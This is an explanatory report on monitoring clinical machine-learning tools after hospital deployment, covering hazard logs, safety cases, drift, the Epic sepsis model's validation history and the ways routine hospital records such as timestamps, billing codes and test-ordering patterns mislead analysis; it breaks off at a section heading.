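# Monitoring Machine-Learning Systems in Hospitals After Release: Finding Unforeseen Hazards in Routine Data

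## Hazards, safety cases and hospital records: the basic ideas

Post-release monitoring means checking a machine-learning system while a hospital uses it, to find out whether it still works as expected and whether it puts patients at risk. Developers build such a system by fitting software to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They test it before release, and experts think through what could go wrong, but some dangers appear only in use. The first signs of these dangers can be in data the hospital already records during care, such as test results, prescriptions, diagnosis codes, incident reports and the software's own logs. These routine data are plentiful and cheap, but they are awkward to use as evidence because staff record them to treat patients, not to study software.

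In this report, "tool" means the machine-learning system in clinical use, and "monitor" means the procedure or software that checks the tool and the care around it. Alerts are the tool's messages to clinical staff about a patient. Alarms are the monitor's signals that the tool or its use may have changed. Monitoring can also involve machine learning, which analysts sometimes use to search hospital data for signs of trouble.

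Hospitals use several kinds of machine-learning tool. A risk score turns data in the patient's record into a number, such as the chance that someone on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader classifies a picture. Clinics in Thailand have used one to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study there that examined how nurses made decisions with the tool as well as how it affected patients. A third kind writes text. An ambient voice tool, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists ambient voice among the technologies that hospitals increasingly use but that its current safety standards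 do not adequately address.

Some kinds of tool are easier to check than others. A sepsis score makes a prediction that can usually be checked days later against a confirmed outcome, such as a diagnosis or a death. (Data scientists call this outcome a label or ground truth.) If the score flags 100 patients and 20 of them turn out to have sepsis, its positive predictive value is 20%. No later outcome shows whether a drafted note is accurate, so an error can stay in the record unnoticed unless someone checks the note against the consultation itself.

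### Hazards, causes and controls

A hypothetical hospital installs a sepsis score on its adult wards. Every hour, the tool takes in each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and latest blood results, and it alerts the nurse in charge when the score passes a threshold. Septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, has a hospital mortality of over 40%, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) in *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

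A hazard is a situation that could lead to patient harm if nobody controls it. In this hospital, one hazard is that a patient is developing sepsis and no alert reaches a nurse. The harm is what may follow, such as late antibiotics and organ failure. The cause may be a blood result that never reached the tool. A control is a measure that prevents the cause or limits the effect. A warning to the IT desk when the laboratory feed stops helps prevent the cause, and the nurses' regular rounds, which continue whatever the score, limit the effect. We distinguish hazard from harm because most patients with a missing alert will be unharmed, since a nurse will notice their condition, so a monitor that counted only deaths would detect the hazard late or never.

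Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards before anything goes wrong. One family of methods applies a fixed list of prompts to each flow of information. *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses five: omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. For the sepsis alert, omission means a missing alert, commission means an alert for a patient who has no sepsis, and so on. Experts then judge each hazard's risk, which combines its severity and likelihood, and enter the result in the hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes such a log as a "continually updated record", and the updating matters as much as the first version. Part of the imaginary hospital's log might look like this.

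| Hazard | Cause | Control | Possible harm | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient who is developing sepsis | Blood results do not reach the tool | Warning when the laboratory feed stops; nurses' regular rounds | Late treatment, organ failure, death | Unlikely, very severe |
| Alert for a patient without sepsis | Fast pulse after surgery | A doctor examines the patient before prescribing | Needless antibiotics or fluids | Common, mostly minor |
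| Alert comes late | Nurse enters readings long after taking them | Ward rule: enter readings within 15 minutes | As for a missing alert | Thought to be low |

Finding a hazard in routine data requires defining it in terms of what the data record. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards this way for the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. One hazard is untreated low blood pressure, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg in a patient who receives no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour. The pressure was that low in 29,089 of 984,269 data points from an American intensive-care database, and in 53.7% of those cases the human clinicians' treatment met the definition of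 the hazard.

The definition makes it possible to count the hazard, but some of the decisions it counts were probably good care, so 54% is not a reliable error rate. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and the decisions counted as unsafe tended to involve patients who were less ill, so the clinicians may have tolerated a low reading on purpose.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The international standard ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case* asks for a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For the sepsis alert the shortest possible version has three lines:

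- Claim: the sepsis alert is safe enough for use on the adult wards of this hospital.
- Argument: experts have identified the ways in which an alert can be missing, late or wrong, and for each of them the hospital has a control that works.
- Evidence: a test on last year's records, a trial month on two wards, and logs of how quickly alerts reached a nurse.

A full safety case repeats this pattern at lower levels. Each hazard in the log gets its own claim ("the hospital controls the loss of blood results") and its own evidence. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it usually rests on assumptions. For example, a test on last year's records is relevant to this year's patients only if the laboratory, the wards and the patients have stayed much the same. Writing this down lets a later reader check it, but does not make the safety case good. The ISO/IEC standard sets requirements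 for the structure of the case and the presence of its contents, but not for the quality of those contents. Jia and colleagues repeat an old worry among safety engineers about "paper safety", in which thorough documents accompany poor practice.

Habli and colleagues object more specifically to writing a safety case once and then filing it, because the tool changes how people on the ward work. Nurses who come to trust the sepsis alert may look less often at patients who have none, which would weaken the regular rounds, the control that was supposed to catch a missing alert. Leaving the final decision to a clinician does not help much, because clinicians either form their own view of every patient, in which case the tool adds little, or accept its advice without being able to check it. The safety case therefore has to cover the tool and its users together, and people's habits are hard to predict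 from a design document. Habli and colleagues conclude that hospitals must keep updating the risks from actual practice, which is the idea behind a dynamic safety case. The same requirement applies outside machine learning. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists processes for monitoring the controls alongside identifying the risks and choosing the controls.

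### Work as imagined, as done and as observed

The third row of the hazard log relies on a ward rule, and rules describe how somebody expects work to go. Safety specialists now widely use a distinction drawn by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is how people think care runs or should run, as in pathways, procedures and safety analyses. Work-as-done is how staff actually carry it out. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and explains why the two will never match exactly. A procedure assumes certain conditions, but the people who write it usually do so at a different time and place from the work, without current knowledge of those conditions.

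PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) gives a hospital example. Nurses in Australia were supposed to bring computers on trolleys everywhere, but they could not take them into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. Insisting on the rule would have been pointless, since other rules sometimes contradicted it. Hollnagel sees the gap between procedure and practice as a source of information about how care runs. He thinks management should neither force practice to fit the procedure nor simply rewrite the procedure to fit practice.

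In the imaginary hospital, the same trolley becomes a safety problem. A nurse leaves it at the door, takes the readings and types them in from memory forty minutes later. The nurse has acted reasonably, but the sepsis tool is now using old readings. The people who wrote the hazard log rated this risk as low because they assumed the nurse would have a computer at the bedside.

Jia and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of York, added a third term, work-as-observed, for what people can infer from recorded data about how care is carried out. They propose comparing it with the work-as-imagined in the safety analysis and using the safety case to bring the two back into agreement. They tried this on the use of beta-blockers after chest surgery, where they used machine learning to analyse the data and did not monitor a clinical tool.

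Work-as-observed can differ from work-as-done because digital records may be misleading or incomplete. In the trolley example, the record may show when a measurement was typed in, not when it was taken. Habli and colleagues mention fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath. No system records this loss, so software may recommend more fluid for someone whom any doctor can see is waterlogged. Other sources have different gaps. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory quotes a review which concluded that the methods hospitals use to detect safety problems "overlap very little" in what they find. Hollnagel advises managers to leave their desks and visit the ward, which is in some tension with analysing databases. Both are probably necessary, because observers cannot be on every ward every night and a database would not have explained the trolley example.

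### Two meanings of continuous learning

Jia and colleagues write about using machine learning to "continuously learn from real hospital data". The phrase is easy to misunderstand, because engineers also use "continuous learning" to mean something quite different.

In the York group's sense of "learning", people learn about a system from its data. Staff at the imaginary hospital see in the records that alerts come late on one ward, find out why, and change the ward routine or the hazard log. The tool's formula changes only if somebody decides to change it. In the other sense, the model retrains itself. The sepsis score, for example, would adjust its own weights every night using data from the latest patients. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, treat such models as one possible way to prevent a loss of accuracy, but add that somebody must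 still check them in case the updates make them worse. Balendran and colleagues noted in 2024 that regulation mainly allowed approval only for "locked" systems, which do not change by themselves.

Post-release monitoring is continuous learning by people rather than by the tool. They may decide to retrain the tool because of what they learn, but this is a deliberate change that the hospital can test and record like any other. A tool that retrains itself needs monitoring even more, because the version on the ward is no longer the one that people tested.

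### Where the idea came from

Safety engineering supplied the hazard log and the safety case. According to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, the oil, nuclear and rail industries developed safety cases after inquiries into their failures showed that counting bad outcomes and complying with standards was not enough. Quality control contributed the practice of plotting a measurement over time and checking whether the latest value lies outside the usual variation, which factories did long before hospitals. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, treat monitoring and updating clinical algorithms as part of the same quality work.

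The third source is drug safety, or pharmacovigilance. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, coined "algorithmovigilance" by analogy. The word appeared in 2019 as the title of a Regenstrief Institute news item about a panel discussion, *Algorithmovigilance*, and Embí made the case for it in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care, which is broader than monitoring a tool's accuracy. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* includes user behaviour, complaints and effects on workflow under the term.

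Drugs are a useful comparison because regulators have long accepted that testing before approval cannot find every side effect. Balendran and colleagues note that pre-approval studies generally include no more than 3,000 people and leave out many patients who have other illnesses or take other medicines. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing even once among 3,000. After approval, therefore, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions, regulators pool the reports, and specialists try to establish whether the drug caused the reactions. One test is whether the symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug, or returns when the patient takes it again.

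Much of this carries over to machine-learning tools. Balendran and colleagues propose that a report about a tool include the software version, the equipment that supplied the data and the sequence of events. Testing for causes may even be easier than with drugs. If the hospital has kept the inputs and the version, investigators can rerun the tool on the same record, changing one component at a time, without putting a patient at risk. However, they cannot recreate the conditions on the ward when the event happened.

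The analogy is weak in other respects. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas the sepsis score depends on the local laboratory, local recording habits and what nurses do with an alert. Harm from a tool is also harder to recognise. A rash after a new medicine stands out, but a patient whose sepsis the tool missed looks like any other patient with sepsis. Voluntary reports will therefore probably catch a smaller share of these failures than of drug reactions, so monitoring has to rely more on routine data.

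### From the record to a revised safety case

Hospitals are only starting to organise this work. Davis and colleagues observe that hospitals have long relied on complaints from users to maintain clinical models. *State of the AI* comes from a radiology group that set up its programme for developing and deploying algorithms in 2019 and began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Salwei, Davis and colleagues are designing a monitoring system for Vanderbilt's hospitals. In *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025), they still found few tools for overseeing AI across a whole organisation.

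In the imaginary hospital, the monitor tracks the share of patients each week whom the tool scores without a recent result for lactate, a substance that rises in the blood in severe sepsis. The share is normally about 10%, but one week it reaches 35% on the surgical wards. This is drift, a change over time in a tool's inputs, outputs or accuracy, and the monitor raises an alarm. Drift is not in itself a hazard, so someone has to investigate whether this change creates one. The hospital should have decided who will investigate before the first alarm. A hazard can also exist without drift, for instance if the tool has always worked badly for one group of patients.

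The investigators find that the surgical wards have bought a bedside analyser, which stores its results in a field that the tool does not read. The tool treats a missing lactate result as normal, so some of the sickest patients now score too low. The existing control gave no warning because the laboratory feed never stopped. The hazard log now includes a new cause and a new control. In the safety case, the test on last year's records no longer counts as evidence for the surgical wards, so the hospital withdraws its claim for them until it has connected the analyser and repeated the test.

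But the 35% figure could have had another cause. If the surgeons had spent that week on minor operations, after which hardly anyone needs a lactate test, the monitor would have raised the same alarm. Only someone who knew the wards or opened the individual records could have told which cause was responsible.

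## Why testing before release misses some hazards

Testing the sepsis score on last year's records, however carefully, could not have shown the imaginary hospital how this year's bedside analyser would affect the scores. Testing misses other hazards for other reasons, and testers can address some of them.

### What good analysis achieves: the AI Clinician

The safety study of the AI Clinician, the experimental dosing system for sepsis, shows how much a team can do before any hospital uses a tool. Festor and colleagues searched their intensive-care database for four hazards, each an underdose or an overdose. One was untreated low blood pressure. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, which is measured near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

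| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 data points |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low blood pressure with too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 53.8% of 661 |
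| Too much fluid | Normal blood pressure, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 |

For each hazard, the researchers compared the treatment clinicians had given with what the AI Clinician recommended for the same patients, repeating the comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI Clinician recommended hazardous treatment significantly less often than clinicians gave it for every hazard except low blood pressure with too little fluid, where the difference was not statistically significant.

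The researchers then used the definitions to retrain the tool. The AI Clinician learns from past treatment which decisions lead to the highest total reward, and the original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The researchers added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions in 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians had made.

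This evidence is useful, and the team obtained it without exposing a patient to the tool. It is weaker than it looks, because the counts come from the training data and use the same four definitions that the penalty targeted. More data would not remove the design's other limits. The study calculated recommendations from old records, so it could not show whether doctors would follow them or what would then happen to patients. It could include only hazards that the database records well enough to define. Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure. They did no testing in the field, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself".

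### Rare events

Suppose a tool harms a patient with probability *p* in each case. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the largest *p* still plausible after a test with no harm is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. This is the rule of three, which gives about 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate after no events in *n* cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

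If no one is harmed in 1,000 test cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, or 300 harms in 100,000 uses. This figure is an upper bound, calculated as 3/*n* for *n* harm-free cases, so the true rate may also be zero. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 cases without harm.

The bound is much looser for small groups. Drug safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 40 of the 1,000 test patients were on dialysis, the bound for dialysis patients would be 3/40, or 7.5%.

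The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that somebody would have noticed the harm. Neither assumption is safe for a sepsis score. A 20-bed ward produces almost 1,000 hourly scores in two days, but they come from about 20 patients, so they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

### Patients who differ from the test patients

Even a very large test can use unrepresentative patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography reader on images from 115,973 women whom five NHS services screened in 2015 and 2016. The system detected more cancers than the first human reader, and its false-positive rate was within the study's preset margin.

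In 2023 the researchers ran the tool at 12 screening sites in London as a silent trial, meaning that it processed live cases but nobody acted on its results. They had set its threshold using the older data. At one service the tool marked 11.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader marked 3.8%. At the other, the tool marked 12.3% and the first reader 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the tool's rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

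The mammography reader's ability to rank the images had hardly changed. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The mammography reader had an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed that, in live use, many more healthy women would have had to come back for further tests.

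### Staff who adapt to the tool

Records from before a tool's release show how staff worked without it, so a test on those records cannot show how staff will react to it. The tool may even change how they work when they are not using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. The study looked only at procedures done without the software. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

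The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors and had no randomised comparison group, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but even a large effect would not have shown up in a test of the software's own accuracy.

Researchers can design a trial to look for some of these reactions. In Jia, Lawton and colleagues' *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), the doctor recommends a dose, sees the tool's recommendation, and then decides. The difference between the doctor's initial recommendation and final decision shows how much the tool influences the decision.

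### Other software and equipment

A tool's inputs usually pass through other companies' products first. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems, which covered seven models. Each model had between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use, and several versions or settings for image processing. One screening unit appeared to have its own processing settings.

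The audit shows how much the equipment varies, but not how much that variation affects an AI's results, because it did not run any AI on these systems. Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a mammography AI recalled about four times as many women after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. Kelly and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own older data, where the tool recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's older one.

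The same thing can happen with text and numbers. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definition of a variable that a tool relies on.

### Causes that nobody imagined

Jia and colleagues' sepsis system recommends the same two treatments as the AI Clinician. In their analysis, a major hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. This is not among the four hazards defined for the AI Clinician, although Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli worked on both studies. Each of those four definitions is based on a patient's condition and dose at a single moment, so none would detect a dangerous jump between two doses that are each acceptable alone.

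Competent people can therefore analyse similar tools and produce different lists of hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have found low reliability in some of the methods that health services use to predict hazards. In their work on medication safety, Jia and colleagues mention a case from outside medicine. Accidents involving the Watchkeeper military drone had very different causes from those in the original safety analysis.

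### Changes after release

A test can cover the right patients, equipment and hazards and still go out of date. Finlayson and colleagues describe several changes that can cause this. Statins changed the risk of heart disease, so older models gave misleading estimates. Hospitals documented more sepsis when payment rules gave them a reason to, which changes the records used to check a sepsis tool. A city hospital that takes over rural clinics gets a different mix of patients. These changes all happen outside the tool, and the people who make them may not know it exists.

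### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known American case is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, an electronic record software company, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The case involves both a weakness that testing could have found and a change that nobody could have tested for.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.63, and its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

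Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's mainly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's first response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. The stricter test seems to us more relevant, because an alert about sepsis that a doctor is already treating has little value. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking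 in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' health system had its first Covid-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. But daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

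The first warning came from nurses at Michigan, who complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital turned the alerts off. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The evidence for this is thinner than the often-repeated story suggests, because the later study of 24 hospitals counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy. Cancelled operations can explain why the share of patients with alerts rose, but not why the total number of alerts rose. The remaining patients may have been sicker, or more of the alerts may have been false, and the counts do not show which. Turning the alerts off was reasonable in either case, because nurses in an overstretched hospital could not act on them all.

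In 2022, Epic released a second version of the product, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The study tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

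The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alerts are still common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly in another. The researchers did not study whether the model reduces deaths, and they caution that the alerts may have influenced the treatment decisions they used to identify sepsis.

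### How far better testing would help

Hospitals could have caught the failure found in the Michigan validation with better testing before release, without monitoring afterward. A hospital could have run the model silently for a few months, made the same comparison and seen the result before any nurse received an alert.

Testing on recent local patients, as the London mammography trial did, removes much of the mismatch between test patients and real ones. It also finds conflicts with the equipment the hospital is using at the time. Rare harms are harder to rule out, because lowering the upper limit on a harm's rate tenfold takes ten times as many cases. Even 30,000 cases with no harm observed do not rule out one that affects one patient in 10,000. A larger and more varied group of experts will think of more possible causes of harm, but no test can show that their list is complete.

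Better testing before release helps least with hazards that arise from staff reactions and later changes, because the evidence does not exist yet. A silent trial hides the tool's output from staff, so it cannot show how they react. A live pilot can show early reactions, but the tool is then already affecting patients, and staff habits may take longer to form than the pilot lasts.

A hospital should repeat its tests at least once a year and after each upgrade it knows about. But repeatedly testing a tool in use is already a form of monitoring, and the interval between tests matters. An annual test could easily have missed the spring of 2020, when the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled in a few weeks.

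## What hospital records capture and how they mislead

Between formal tests, a monitor has to rely on what the hospital already records. What each kind of entry can show about a tool depends on who makes it, when they usually make it, and why.

| Source | Who or what records it, and when | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Nurses on their rounds, or bedside equipment continuously | Noticing when a patient gets worse |
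| Laboratory results | The laboratory system, after a clinician has ordered the test | Diagnosis and adjusting treatment |
| Medication orders | The prescriber, usually before the dose | Instructing nurses and pharmacists |
| Medication administrations | The nurse, at the bedside or later in the shift | Showing what the patient received |
| Infusion pump logs | The pump, at each start, stop or change of rate | Operating and checking the pump |
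| Diagnosis codes | Medical coders, usually after the visit or stay | Payment and statistics |
| Free text | Doctors and nurses, during or after care | Telling colleagues what they found and thought |
| Tool logs | The tool's software, at each score or alert | Finding technical faults |

Staff also file incident reports when they notice that something has gone wrong.

### Orders, doses and the times attached to them

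Several of these sources may describe the same dose of a drug. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues, 2019) describes a project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that compares orders, nurses' entries and pump logs for continuous infusions of high-risk drugs, to catch dosing errors within minutes. The software monitors medication rather than a machine-learning tool, but a monitor for a sepsis score would need much of the same data.

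The team treats the pump log as the true record of what the patient received. If the nurse's entry differs from the order but the pump ran at the ordered rate, the mistake is probably in the documentation. If the pump ran at the wrong rate, the patient may be in danger.

The comparison depends on lining up the three sources by time, which is hard because a nurse's entry has both an action time, when the nurse gave the dose, and a filing time, when the entry reached the system. Suppose the sepsis tool sends an alert at 14:00, and the nurse gives an antibiotic at 14:10 and records it at 15:00. An analyst who uses the filing time will conclude that treatment came an hour after the alert, and a monitor that checks at 14:30 will find no treatment.

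In an emergency, a doctor at the bedside may ask the nurse to raise a dose and enter the order afterwards, so for a while the record shows a dose with no matching order. The Cincinnati software waits 30 minutes for the order before it reports an error. A longer wait would prevent more false reports, but real errors would continue for longer before the software reported them.

A laboratory result has at least three times: when staff took the sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these can be hours apart. If staff take a sample at 06:00 and the laboratory produces the result at 08:00, an analyst who dates the result 06:00 will wrongly assume that the tool had it when calculating the 07:00 score.

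The Cincinnati team met other traps:

- Staff run a pump fast to fill its tubing before connecting the patient, and in the log this can look like an overdose.
- A doctor could order intravenous nutrition in free text at whatever rate makes nutrition and feeds add up to 12 millilitres an hour, and software would have to work out the dose.
- In a sample of 8,000 pump records from neonatal intensive care, only 68% had both a valid patient number and a valid drug identifier, so the team could not reliably link the rest.

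The unlinked third is probably not random, since staff are more likely to skip identifiers when they are in a hurry. Kirkendall and colleagues report their experience from more than half a dozen projects. They do not measure how often each problem occurs, so another hospital can use their list to decide where to look but not to estimate its own error rate.

### Events that leave no entry

A drug order does not show that the patient received the drug. An early version of the Cincinnati group's software for predicting kidney injury counted orders instead of doses given, and it overestimated how many patients were at risk.

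Missing entries are harder to interpret than wrong ones. If no note follows a sepsis alert, the nurse may have examined the patient and found nothing wrong, or may have ignored the alert. The tool's log lists the alerts it sent but not those it should have sent. To find patients the tool failed to score, whoever monitors it needs a separate list of everyone on the ward at the time.

### Codes written for billing

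Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, gives an example from German general practice. A patient has slightly raised blood pressure that does not yet need medication. The doctor enters the code for essential hypertension because it is the closest available, justifies the follow-up visit and avoids a query about coverage. In the database, this patient looks the same as someone with clear-cut hypertension, and routine error checks will not catch this because the code is valid.

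With sepsis, the codes err in the other direction and undercount cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* reports that 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis in 2019 according to their medical records, but only 1.0% or 1.4% did according to diagnosis codes, depending on which codes the researchers counted. A hospital with similar coding that used codes to confirm sepsis would miss about two thirds or more of its cases and count many correct alerts as false.

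The undercount varies over time, so the monitor cannot reliably follow changes in sepsis. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* shows that between 2009 and 2018, the incidence of sepsis there rose by 2.8% a year according to clinical data but fell by 2.9% or 4.0% a year according to two methods that used codes. In the United States, awareness and financial incentives have increased the coding of sepsis, according to evidence cited in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a correction factor from elsewhere, or on its own from five years ago.

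### Tests that exist because someone was worried

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) give clear evidence in *Biases in electronic health record data* that ordinary working habits shape hospital data. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals during a one-year period in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they chose one result per patient at random and tried to predict whether the patient would be alive three years after the study year ended.

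One set of models predicted survival from a laboratory test's result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Another set used the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, instead of the result. All the models adjusted for age, sex and race. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved predictions over age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

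Survival was lower among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am (85.4%) than among those with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, so the time of the test reflects their judgement. Patients tested in the early morning are also more often inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference.

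Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple to isolate the effect, and a full prediction of survival would also include diagnoses, drugs and other data. Their finding means that whether and when a patient was tested is information about the patient, and that analysts who treat it as noise will misread the data. It does not imply that a doctor should care more about the hour of a test than about its result.

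Leaving out patients with incomplete data can skew an analysis towards sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with severe illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Suppose an analyst at the imaginary hospital checks the sepsis score only in patients who have a lactate result, because the score is more reliable for them. Most of these patients have a result because someone already suspected that they were very ill. The analysis therefore leaves out the patients nobody was worried about, for whom a missing alert would matter most.

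### Suspicion as a predictor

Tools can use the same clues. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, the order itself may raise the patient's score, and the alert reaches staff who are already acting on that suspicion. Yang and colleagues argue that hospitals can mistake this for early warning. They distinguish it from data leakage, in which a model is tested on information that was not yet available. The doctor's order was in the record at the time, so a check for leakage will not detect the problem.

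The main example is an evaluation of an early version of the Epic sepsis model. The model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers used all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. The updated version did much better in a similar check, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 overall and 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

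Excluding later predictions also changes the mix of cases, so the size of the drop does not measure how much of a model's performance depends on clinicians' suspicion. Clinicians may also have been worried before they ordered anything, so even the lower figure may reflect some of their judgement. Yang and colleagues suggest that hospitals choose a recorded sign of suspicion in advance, such as the first culture order, evaluate the tool only on predictions made before that sign, and repeat the analysis with other signs. They propose this as a framework and have not tested it on data.

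The argument also matters after release. If staff come to rely on the sepsis score and wait for an alert before ordering a lactate test, the tool loses one of its clues. Its accuracy may fall even though neither the patients nor the software has changed.

### Changing definitions and deleted data

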